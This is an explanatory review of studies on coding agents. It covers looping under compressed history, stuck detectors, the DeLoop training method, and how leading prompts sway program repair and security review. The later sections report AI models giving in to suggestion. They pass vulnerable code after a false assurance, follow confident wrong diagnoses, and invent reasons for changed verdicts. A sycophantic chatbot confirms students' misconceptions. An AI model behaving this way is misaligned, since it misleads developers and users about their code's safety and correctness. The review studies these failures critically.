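The Gemini rows cover only tasks long enough to trigger compression. Over all 300 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3%. Harsher compression made Qwen3-8B loop more often, with a rate of 51.0% at a threshold of 8,192 tokens and 64.7% at 2,048. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, looping about equally often either way.

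Loops also occur outside CodeGym. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, the untrained model averaged 16.6 unproductive duplicate calls per task.

### Whether loops cause failure

All six models that Chen and colleagues compared failed more often in runs where they looped. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs with loops and 12% of those without, and Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68% respectively. This doesn't prove that loops cause failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, and a longer run has more opportunities to repeat something. In compressed runs of Qwen3-8B, looping actions made up 4.1% of the first five steps but 42.8% of steps 16 to 20.

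Repeated calls that returned something new were also linked to failure. With the full history, the odds of failure were 2.00 times as high in runs that contained such a call, and 1.62 times as high in runs with exact loops. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the lack of new information caused the failures.

A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent solves more tasks. Training with the DeLoop method, described below, cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%. If loops caused the whole 17.2-point difference in failure rates, the success rate should have risen by about $0.512\times 17.2\approx 8.8$ percentage points, but it rose by only 0.8 points, from 25.1% to 25.9%.

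For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2. This match suggests that loops matter for the larger model, but training can also raise success in ways other than reducing loops. Qwen3-8B, trained only on examples from other environments, solved 31.3% of the CodeGym tasks while still looping in 55.3% of them. Loops clearly waste steps and may cause larger models to fail some tasks, but much of their link with failure probably comes from task difficulty.

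### Lost records and unused records

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on what causes the loops. They took 300 compressed histories that ended just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the latest completed call and its result and one without it, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The two versions differed only in the record, so losing it must have caused the increase.

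A one-line record of the call and its result reduced repetition almost as much as the original record. At 150 points where the model had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with the one-line version, and 43.3% with no record. A summary could therefore preserve most of the benefit in very little space.

But models also repeat calls whose records are still in the prompt word for word. Under compression, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs did this, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. The 25.2% is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history, so compression seems to add a second source of loops without changing the first one much.

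Runs with the full history average 12 steps. With a 3.3% chance of repetition at each step, the chance of at least one repeat in 12 steps is $1-0.967^{12}\approx 0.33$. This is only a rough illustration, because the 3.3% covers only repeats of the latest call and the steps aren't independent. The record also has less effect as the history grows. For calls that the model later repeated in a loop, it repeated the call in 4.9% of samples taken immediately after first running it and in 16.5% of samples taken at the later point, even though the record was still present.

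These experiments don't show why a model fails to use a record it has. In the server example, the agent needed both to remember the earlier search and to work out that the search would return the same server until the agent marked that server as visited.

### Repetition in real projects

In repository work, agents often hit the same error several times. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 60 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench and looked for repeated *failure signatures*, meaning the first error line of a failing output with numbers, memory addresses and file paths removed. Unlike the definition of a looping action, this measure can detect a cycle of slightly different edits that fail the same test.

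The same failure signature appeared more than once in 45 of the 60 runs, and 51% of the total cost came after the first repetition. Those 45 runs included 36 of the 50 successful runs and nine of the ten failed ones. More than half of the cost after a repetition went to runs that eventually succeeded. Editing and retesting until an error disappears is ordinary debugging, and an early repetition is a weak predictor of how the run will end.

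*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed rules to 2,500 runs from five combinations of harness and model. The runs were on SWE-bench Verified, the same 500 tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção used. Four of the rules concern repetition or lack of progress.

| Pattern | Rule | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least 10 searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test run | 41.1% | 56.1% |
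| Re-read churn | The same file read at least three times within 10 actions, with no edit to it in between | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Redundant search | The same search query at least twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Tool oscillation | At least two cycles of reading, editing and rereading a file in which the edit failed or a later one overwrote it | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Search loops were the clearest warning sign, but based on the number of runs in each group, 66% of runs with a search loop still succeeded, compared with 78% of runs without one. A harness that stopped every run at its first search loop would end about two runs that would have succeeded for each one that would have failed. Search loops were also about twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones (67.6% and 34.2%), so they may partly reflect difficulty.

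The same five combinations also ran the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Search loops and re-read churn were again more common in failed runs, although the link with re-read churn was weaker. Redundant searches and tool oscillation were now more common in successful runs. A rule that identifies struggling runs on one set of tasks can therefore flag successful runs more often than failed ones on another, even with the same agents.

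Results also vary between harnesses. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 runs from 126 configurations, each a pairing of a harness with a model. Runs with a lower error rate were more likely to succeed in 47 configurations, while runs with a higher error rate were more likely to succeed in 48. The researchers suggest that a long sequence of actions after an error often means that an agent designed for open-ended exploration is lost, but can be persistent repair in a harness built around a tight cycle of editing and testing.

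Frequent revisiting is usually a bad sign, unlike a repeated error, whose meaning can reverse from one harness to another. In at least 88% of the configurations, fewer revisits and less backtracking were associated with success. But the strength of the association varied greatly between configurations, so a numerical limit chosen for one harness may be wrong for another. The harness explained 64% of the variation in how the number of turns related to success, while the model family explained 10%.

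### Stuck detectors, blockers and better summaries

Some harnesses try to detect when an agent is stuck. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, flags a run when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row. This rule is strict enough that it doesn't flag most debugging, but it would miss the server example, which had only three matching searches with other work in between. It could also interrupt an agent that is polling a slow server.

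Chen and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen3-8B with compressed history. The first three below take effect when a detector flags the agent as stuck, and the last two are versions of their own training method.

| Remedy | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| End the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |
| Remind the model | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |
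| Have the model criticise its own work | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
| Block duplicate calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| List past actions in the summary | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.51 |
| Retrieve relevant past steps | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.34 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
| DeLoop with examples from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.94 |

Most rows come from a single run over 300 tasks, so differences of two or three percentage points in the share of tasks solved could easily be due to chance.

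The blocker refuses to run a duplicate call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Its loop rate includes the calls it refused, and only 5.7% of runs executed a repeat. But the model still proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and each refused call used up a turn. This kind of blocker could do harm in a software project, where the test command usually stays the same after an edit. If the blocker checked only the call, it would return the old result and hide the effect of the edit.

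Reflection, in which the model criticises its own work before continuing, made almost no difference. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 can break a loop within a single output, but here it increased the loop rate to 63.3%. The success rate also rose, to 29.3%, another sign that loops and failure don't always occur together.

Better summaries helped less than the record experiment might suggest. Six alternative styles of summary had loop rates between 50.0% and 62.7%, and the one with a ledger of past actions did worst. A summary can restore a lost record, but the model may still not use it. Retrieval brought the rate down to 42.7%, still well above the 29.0% with the full history.

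### Training on the agent's own loops

DeLoop turns the loops in an agent's runs into training examples. Each example contains the history before a looping action, the looping action, and the first later action that was neither a repeat nor the same call. In the server example, the model learns to prefer marking the server as visited over searching again.

The training method, *direct preference optimization*, uses the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. For a history $x$, a preferred action $y^+$ and a looping action $y^-$, it minimises

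$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities from the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those from the original model, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.05, controls how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more probable relative to the looping one. Nobody has to label the examples or know whether the run solved its task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

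Both halves of the pair matter. Training the model only to imitate the preferred actions left the loop rate at 37.7%.

The trained model avoids loops partly by finishing sooner. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained one chose the recorded better action in 19.2% of cases, slightly less often than the original (20.8%), but it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, compared with 3.6% before. Answering sooner did not measurably lower the success rate on the 164 tasks where the trained model now answers within four steps on average. Both models succeeded in 30.1% of runs on these tasks, the original in 13.0 steps and the trained one in 2.7. Shorter runs don't fully explain the lower loop rate, because the share of looping actions in steps 6 to 10 also fell, from 22.3% to 4.1%.

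A tendency to finish early could hurt a coding agent, since checking the work after an edit is associated with success. The training also reduced useful repeats, in which the same call returns something new (as when an agent reruns tests after an edit), from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps. DeLoop therefore needs to be tested on repository work before its savings can justify using it there. Developers who use a commercial model through its standard interface usually can't retrain it this way, so they depend on remedies outside the model.

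### Redirecting a stuck agent

Preventing one repeated call won't help an agent that is stuck because its whole approach is wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 150 tasks that at least one of three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed. They attribute most failures to flawed reasoning, including persistence with a failing approach, and found that such failures took about 3.5 times as many steps as successes. For OpenHands, 80% of successful tasks ended within 25 rounds, and 80% of failed tasks ended within 54.

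Their remedy is a second agent, the Expert, that reviews the work of the first, the Executor. The Executor must consult the Expert at key points, such as before it writes a fix. The Expert also reviews the history every 25 rounds and intervenes if it detects that progress has stalled or the strategy is flawed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, the pair solved 24 of 108 tasks that OpenHands had failed. OpenHands alone with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved seven.

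The result supports outside review, but it is weak evidence about loops. The most common corrections among the 24 tasks involved misread test output (six tasks), fixes that only hid the symptom (five) and control-flow errors (five). In the example Liu and colleagues present in detail, the Expert supplied missing knowledge before the Executor had begun to loop, by pointing out that a database program takes its security settings from environment variables, not the command line. The researchers also based the Expert's prompt on failure types they had identified in the same set of tasks, which may have given it an advantage. The comparison with a newer model doesn't show how many of the 108 tasks the original agent would have solved on a second attempt.

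Li and colleagues tested a guard aimed more directly at unproductive loops. It first sets a turn budget for each repository:

$$B=1.25\times Q_{90}$$

$Q_{90}$ is the 90th percentile of the number of turns in earlier successful runs. The guard checks for repeated failure signatures, frequent errors or a run that exceeds the budget. Any of these can trigger a language model to judge whether the agent is stuck. If the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the guard summarises the agent's recent actions and prompts it to try something else. The guard normally ends the run only if the pattern returns and the model reaches the same verdict.

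On 277 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Code, the guard alone reduced costs by 7.1% with Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet 5 and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus 4.8. These savings are modest, but unlike a universal limit, the budget adapts to each repository and agent. Setting the budget requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. The experiment used the benchmark's grader to determine this, but a development team would need a substitute, such as whether a reviewer accepted the change.

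## Leading questions and mistaken diagnoses

An agent can also waste a run when the request directs it to the wrong problem. For example, a developer might ask it to investigate the text API when the actual fault is a misspelt function name in the "summarise" button's code.

A *leading question* is a request whose wording assumes or favours a particular answer. It causes harm when that answer is wrong and the agent trusts the wording over the code, logs and tests.

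Some leading questions presuppose a cause. "Fix the race condition in this function" assumes that the function has a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. If it doesn't have one, the agent has to contradict the user to be right. In other leading questions, the user asks for confirmation, as in "this is secure, right?"

A developer can also lead the agent after it has answered. "Are you sure?" contains no new evidence, but it hints that the answer was wrong. Suppose an agent's verdict on whether some code is secure is right with probability $p$. When challenged, it abandons a right verdict with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. Its accuracy after the challenge is

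$$p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b$$

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time ($p=0.8$) and, when challenged, gives up a fifth of its right answers ($a=0.2$) and corrects half of its wrong ones ($b=0.5$). Its accuracy falls to 74% because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. At that starting accuracy, the challenge helps only if $b$ is more than four times $a$.

### True hints and legitimate instructions

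Wording alone doesn't show whether a leading request is harmful. "Fix the race condition" is a useful hint if the race condition exists. Developers often know things the agent can't see, such as that a fault appears only when many people use the site at once. The agent should therefore check hints against the code rather than ignore them.

Developers are also entitled to make decisions the agent wouldn't have made. "Retry failed requests three times" is a design choice, and the agent should carry it out even if the API works perfectly. "The API is down, so add retries" combines that choice with a factual claim, which isn't the developer's to decide. A good agent would point out that retries won't fix the button, and add them if the developer still wants them.

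### A wrong diagnosis in 538 repair tasks

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, measured how a mistaken diagnosis affects program repair. They gave five models the descriptions and faulty programs for 538 short Python problems from RunBugRun, a collection of faulty programs with tests. The models also received one of three instructions. The first correctly identified the bug and described the correction. The second confidently attributed the bug to a different part of the program and described a change to make there. The third contained no diagnosis and only asked the model to find and correct any logical errors.

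The table shows the share of problems for which the repaired program passed every test, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.3 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% | 15.6 |

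Chance can't explain these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, solved 175 problems only when given the correct diagnosis and 13 only when given the wrong one. All five models also did worse with no diagnosis than with the correct one. The three open models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. The paper makes this last claim about all five models in its text, but only about the open ones in the caption of its chart.

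In one problem, a program that walks along a grid called the method `to_back`, but the code defined it as `to_backt`. When Qwen3-Coder was told, wrongly, that the bug was in the code for right turns, it rewrote that code and left the misspelling, and the program passed 5 of 99 tests. When given the correct diagnosis, it fixed the misspelling, but the program still passed only 30 tests, so even the "correct" diagnosis was incomplete.

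Even with a wrong diagnosis, the models solved 56% to 85% of the problems. The instructions were designed to leave the real bug in place, so when the models succeeded, they must usually have repaired it anyway. Jaiswal and colleagues call the pattern "blind obedience", which is too strong for most of the runs.

The correct and incorrect instructions also differed in tone, which could explain some of the difference in results. The correct ones used phrases like "I noticed" or "I think", while the incorrect ones sounded like a senior developer who had no doubts. The paper describes both kinds as human-generated, but its appendix includes prompts for generating them, which suggests that a language model wrote at least some. Real developers' mistakes may be less specific and more hesitant.

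### Rejecting a diagnosis and acting on it

In a separate request, Jaiswal and colleagues showed each model the faulty program and the wrong diagnosis, and asked whether the diagnosis pointed to the actual cause. The models overwhelmingly said it didn't. Yet they solved fewer problems when told to act on the wrong diagnoses than when given correct ones.

The result may occur because only the judging request requires the model to assess whether the diagnosis is true. The repair request is for a program and presents the diagnosis as settled, so a model can write the repair without assessing the diagnosis, even if it would reject the diagnosis when asked.

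The paper concludes that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway. The judging test doesn't establish this, because it included only wrong diagnoses, so a model that answered "incorrect" every time would have had a perfect score. The test needed correct diagnoses too, to show whether the models could tell the difference. The result is still a reason to ask a model to judge a diagnosis before it attempts a repair, but it doesn't show how reliable that judgement would be.

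### Repeated wrong instructions

The next experiment tracked the damage over up to five further attempts, using only problems where the wrong diagnosis had left the program failing more tests than before. On each attempt, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new misleading instruction based on the current code, without seeing any test results. The model under test received this instruction along with a failing test.

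Models left most of these problems unsolved, and their success rate didn't rise as evidence from failing tests accumulated. Jaiswal and colleagues interpret this as sustained obedience. But they counted a run as obedient whenever tests still failed at the end, whether or not the model had followed the instructions. They also counted runs as obedient when the model reached its output limit without producing a program.

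The problem appears in one of the researchers' own examples, in which Qwen3-Coder started with a program that passed 25 of 103 tests. The first new instruction was to remove a special case, which was good advice, and the score rose to 90. The model then made no changes in response to the next two instructions. The fourth pass reduced the score to 13, and the fifth restored it to 90. The researchers classified this run as obedient because 13 tests still failed at the end.

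Finally, the models got five attempts to repair the damaged programs using failing tests and no outside diagnosis. Most programs remained broken, and the few recoveries came mainly in the first two attempts. In an earlier experiment, models that started from the original faulty programs had recovered far more often. The paper attributes the difference to the damaged starting point, but the damaged group included only problems that a model had already failed six times, so they were probably harder than those in the earlier experiment.

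"Irrecoverable" is also a misleading term for this damage. The main text defines it as doing no better than the original faulty program, but the procedure in the appendix counts any program that still fails a test. In an ordinary project, the developer can restore the version from before the bad edit. The experiment didn't allow this, so it provides little evidence about lasting damage, but its results are a good reason to undo a mistaken fix before asking for another.

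### Obedience, sycophancy and reasoning

*Sycophancy* means giving a user's apparent view or wish more weight than the evidence warrants, a habit that training on human preferences may encourage. It is doubtful that the repair experiment measured sycophancy. The wrong diagnosis was worded as an order to change a particular part of the program, and the researchers accepted only code as an answer. A model couldn't object or ask a question, so it could only follow the order or silently ignore it and repair something else.

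In everyday work, silently disregarding an order is also a fault. The best response would often be to explain why the diagnosis looks wrong. The results show that a confident wrong order makes repairs worse, but an experiment that allows only code can't determine whether the model missed the error or detected a possible error and followed the order anyway.

Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that the fault is architectural, meaning it is built into the models and more reasoning won't remove it. They tested zero, low and medium reasoning on 100 problems. More reasoning didn't improve pass rates, and for most models they fell because the models used up their 5,000-token limit before writing any code. But this test used the instruction with no diagnosis, so it measured ordinary repair under a tight limit and leaves open whether reasoning helps a model resist a wrong diagnosis.

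The sample is also small. With 100 problems and a pass rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a moderate improvement. The drop caused by the wrong diagnosis ranged from 11.0 to 30.5 points across the models, which suggests that training matters at least as much as anything the models have in common.

### Telling a reviewer that code is secure

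Code review is a cleaner test of suggestion because the model only has to give a verdict. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with known security flaws and 250 files in which developers had fixed such flaws. Some prompts were neutral, some suggested that the code was secure, and some asserted that it didn't contain a particular kind of flaw, which was false for the vulnerable files. The table shows how often the models flagged a file.

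| Model | Vulnerable, neutral | Vulnerable, "secure" | Vulnerable, named flaw denied | Fixed, neutral | Fixed, named flaw denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 74.1% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.1% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 94.7% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
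| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

A mild suggestion barely affected four of the models, but a specific false assurance made every model flag fewer vulnerable files. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost all of them to flagging nine.

Under neutral wording, the models flagged nearly as many fixed files as vulnerable ones, so the neutral results are much less impressive than they look. In a sample of the flags on fixed files, about a quarter pointed to other real bugs and the rest were false alarms. When a model correctly flagged a vulnerable file under neutral wording, it often gave the wrong reason, in 46% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

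For Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the false assurance seems to have removed mostly flags that misidentified the flaw. Under neutral wording, Opus flagged 95.7% of vulnerable files and identified the real flaw in 54.0% of those, or about 52% of all vulnerable files. With the assurance, it flagged 88.8% and identified the real flaw in 61.5% of those, or about 55% of all vulnerable files. For Sonnet, the overall share rose from about 41% to 44%. One possible reason is that denying a particular kind of flaw in the prompt directs the model's attention to it. GPT-4o-mini did poorly even by this measure, correctly identifying only eight flaws after the assurance.

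A "secure" verdict is useful to a developer only if the model gives it more often for safe code than for unsafe code. Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{verdict})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{verdict})}=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{unsafe})}$$

After the specific assurance, GPT-4o-mini passed 98.0% of the fixed files and 96.4% of the vulnerable ones, a ratio of about 1.02. The model was mostly repeating the developer's claim, so a developer who thought the code had an even chance of being safe should still think so after a pass. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio is about 2.6, so a pass would raise an even chance to roughly 72%.

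### Telling a reviewer that code has passed its checks

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested subtler wording on eight models. Their main set contained 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the 435 corrected versions. They kept the code the same and changed the text around it in four ways:

- **Stakes.** A sentence about how recognising safe code keeps development moving, or one about the damage from a missed vulnerability.
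- **Task.** A request to verify that the code follows security guidelines, or to identify potential violations of them.
- **Verdict.** A statement that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE.
- **Checks.** A statement that the code had passed or not passed its security checks before merging.

The table shows how many percentage points more of the vulnerable functions each model detected with the alarming version than with the reassuring one.

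| Model | Stakes | Task | Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 36.30 | 14.97 | 9.24 | 9.69 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 34.95 | 29.66 | 40.92 | 20.44 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 29.68 | 25.98 | −9.44 | 21.61 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 25.50 | 30.38 | 27.70 | 9.66 |
| GPT 5.2 | 21.48 | 11.49 | −9.28 | −0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.89 | 5.56 | 4.25 | 7.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19.81 | 22.00 | 25.39 | 16.61 |
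| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.59 | 16.89 | 28.05 | 10.08 |

The models' answers didn't always shift towards the suggestion. GPT 5.2 detected fewer flaws when told that an analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE, and Mistral's answers shifted in opposite directions after an explicit verdict and a failed check. How the prompt described the stakes and the task had a more consistent effect. The sentence about keeping development moving lowered detection by an average of 25.38 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about missed vulnerabilities left it almost unchanged. Asking for violations raised detection by 16.11 points.

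Asking for violations raised false alarms almost exactly as much as detections, so these results don't show that developers should always ask for them. Across all the models and wordings, including statements about the code's author, each extra point of detection came with about 0.99 points of extra false alarms. The wording changed how readily the models called code vulnerable but hardly affected their ability to tell vulnerable code from corrected code.

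The models sometimes changed their verdict first and then invented a reason for it. When told that a senior security engineer had written the code, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had judged safe when the prompt was neutral. It identified the real flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more, and was clearly wrong about five. In one case it reported a dangling pointer that didn't exist and missed an unchecked assumption that could crash the program.

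A model can reasonably change its verdict when told that code failed a security check, because the failure is evidence about the code. If a usually reliable scanner reports a vulnerability, a sensible reviewer who can't settle the question will flag more code, including some that is safe. Shahriar and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to argue that a model using this evidence properly would inspect the code more closely, which shouldn't increase false alarms. Verdicts that change with the stakes are better evidence of bias, since a sentence about the cost of delays contains no information about the code. The prompts also limited explanations to ten words and didn't let the models run anything, so an agent that can run tests might be harder to sway.

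### Novices with a sycophantic assistant

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied what happens to people who follow such an assistant. They asked 24 undergraduates to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a chatbot instructed to support their beliefs for one program and a chatbot without that instruction for the other. They wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes.

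The researchers scored each program on data it hadn't seen, using the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. They set the faulty program's score at 0% and the fully corrected program's at 100%. On this scale, students with the ordinary chatbot averaged an improvement of 49.3%. Those with the sycophantic one averaged 4.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

The students expressed misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree. But they spent 47.4% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot acting on unhelpful advice that confirmed a mistaken belief, compared with 3% of their time with the other. One student asked about an irrelevant problem, received code for it, and spent several exchanges trying to make that code run. Corrections didn't always work either, as another student dismissed an accurate one and later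 rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

Only seven of the 24 students described a difference in how agreeable the two chatbots were, and the students as a group rated both about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. Novices therefore can't rely on noticing when an assistant is simply agreeing with them.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary assistants. One chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic, and both received a list of the student's misconceptions from another model that had seen the solutions, so the better chatbot had help that an ordinary assistant lacks. The students used a chat window and changed the code themselves, whereas a coding agent could have run the program and seen the score. The study shows how much damage a chatbot can do by agreeing with users, but it didn't measure how often today's agents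 do this.

### Three prompts for the "summarise" button

Suppose the button's code calls `fetchSumary`, but the function is named `fetchSummary`. The browser logs an error saying that `fetchSumary` is not defined, and it sends no request to the text API. The table compares how two imaginary agents would respond to three prompts.

| Prompt | Agent that follows the evidence | Agent that follows the suggestion |
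|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "The button does nothing. Find the cause and show me the evidence before changing anything." | Reports the misspelling and cites the log | Has no suggestion to follow, so probably reports the misspelling too |
| Correct lead: "The button's code misspells a function name. Fix it." | Corrects the name | Corrects the name |
| Wrong lead: "The text API is down. Add code to retry the request." | Reports the misspelling and points out that no request was sent | Adds retries, and the button still does nothing |

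The correct lead produces the same good result from both agents, so a developer whose guesses are usually right may never discover that the agent is just following them. The wrong lead shows the difference between the two agents. A developer can also check for this without inventing a false diagnosis. After getting an answer to a leading prompt, they can restore the original files and ask the neutral question in a new conversation, so that the earlier suggestion is no longer in the agent's prompt.

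If the diagnosis changes from "the API is down" to "the name is misspelt" while the code and the log stay the same, the wording of the question probably caused the change. Sampling could also have caused it, so repeating each conversation a few times gives a clearer answer. Agreement between the conversations supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because a model can make the same mistake under any wording.

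The evidence each answer cites is more useful than a count of answers. If the API were down, the browser would show a failed request, whereas for a misspelt name it would show an error and no request. The developer can check this in a few seconds without knowing which answer the agent prefers.

### Neutral wording and a diagnosis before the fix

The best evidence in these studies for using neutral wording comes from the preparations for *Invisible Saboteurs*. Bo and colleagues tested their ordinary and sycophantic chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 open-ended ones. For the questions with a misconception, a language model acting as judge rated the ordinary chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic chatbot's 23% of the time. For the open-ended questions, the figures were 52.5% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain. In pilot studies,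 the two chatbots also behaved alike when given requests like "tell me what's wrong with the code", which don't reveal a belief for the chatbot to agree with.

But neutral wording also withholds true hints, and in the repair experiment a correct diagnosis was better than none for every model. Let $R$ be the success rate with a right diagnosis, $W$ the rate with a wrong one and $N$ the rate with none. Stating a diagnosis as fact pays off only if the chance that it is right exceeds

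$$\frac{N-W}{R-W}$$

For example, the threshold is 50% when the rates are 90%, 60% and 75%. A developer who has just read the error log should probably mention what it shows, while one who is guessing should leave the guess out.

A developer can also present the hint as a suspicion, for example, "The API was slow yesterday, so I suspect it, but check the other possibilities first." The agent then has the information but is free to reject the suggested cause. This seems a sensible compromise, although Jaiswal and colleagues didn't test a hedged version of their wrong diagnoses.

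Asking for a diagnosis before a fix treats the cause as a separate question. The judging test suggests that this could expose some wrong diagnoses, but the model never saw its own verdict before being asked for the repair, so the benefit is only inferred. A request to a coding agent should also ask for an observation that supports the diagnosis, such as a log entry or a failing test, because a model can invent a plausible reason for a verdict it has already given.

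For security review, "Is this secure?" is also better than "this is secure, right?", but the models flagged most of the fixed files even when the wording was neutral. Asking for the exact line, an input that triggers the flaw and a test that demonstrates it gives the developer something to check. Two students in *Invisible Saboteurs* said that when they use everyday chatbots, they always ask for alternatives or for the weaknesses of their ideas, while others said that repeatedly asking "are you sure?" was futile. One had told ChatGPT in its standing instructions to put honesty before validation, and reported that it made no difference.

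## Why agents comply when they should object

The models that rejected a wrong diagnosis when asked to judge it still repaired fewer programs when told to act on it. This kind of compliance has three main explanations, which make different predictions.

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't know enough to object. If so, it should make the same mistake when asked a neutral question, and more reasoning should help.

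Agents may also comply because training on human preferences rewarded agreement. If so, people's recorded choices should favour agreeable answers, and the model should drift towards a user's opinion even when the user hasn't told it to do anything.

Training to follow instructions may also have taught the model to refuse too rarely. It would then carry out a pointless request even when the user had expressed no opinion, perhaps just after describing the request as pointless. Explicit permission to decline should reduce the problem.

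### The evidence on human preferences

Earlier writers had suggested that human feedback could cause sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested the idea on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When users challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

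Agents sometimes accept a user's false claim even when they can give the correct answer. One test used 15 famous poems and counted only cases where the assistant could name the poet when asked. When the user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, the assistant often analysed it as Plath's without correcting the user.

The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of human preferences. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had preferred, with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

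Anthropic had trained a reward model for Claude 2 partly on these preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each with one answer that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user. It scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

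The effect of training was less clear. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways, giving more biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes more often. But it was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with the reward model used in reinforcement learning also reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

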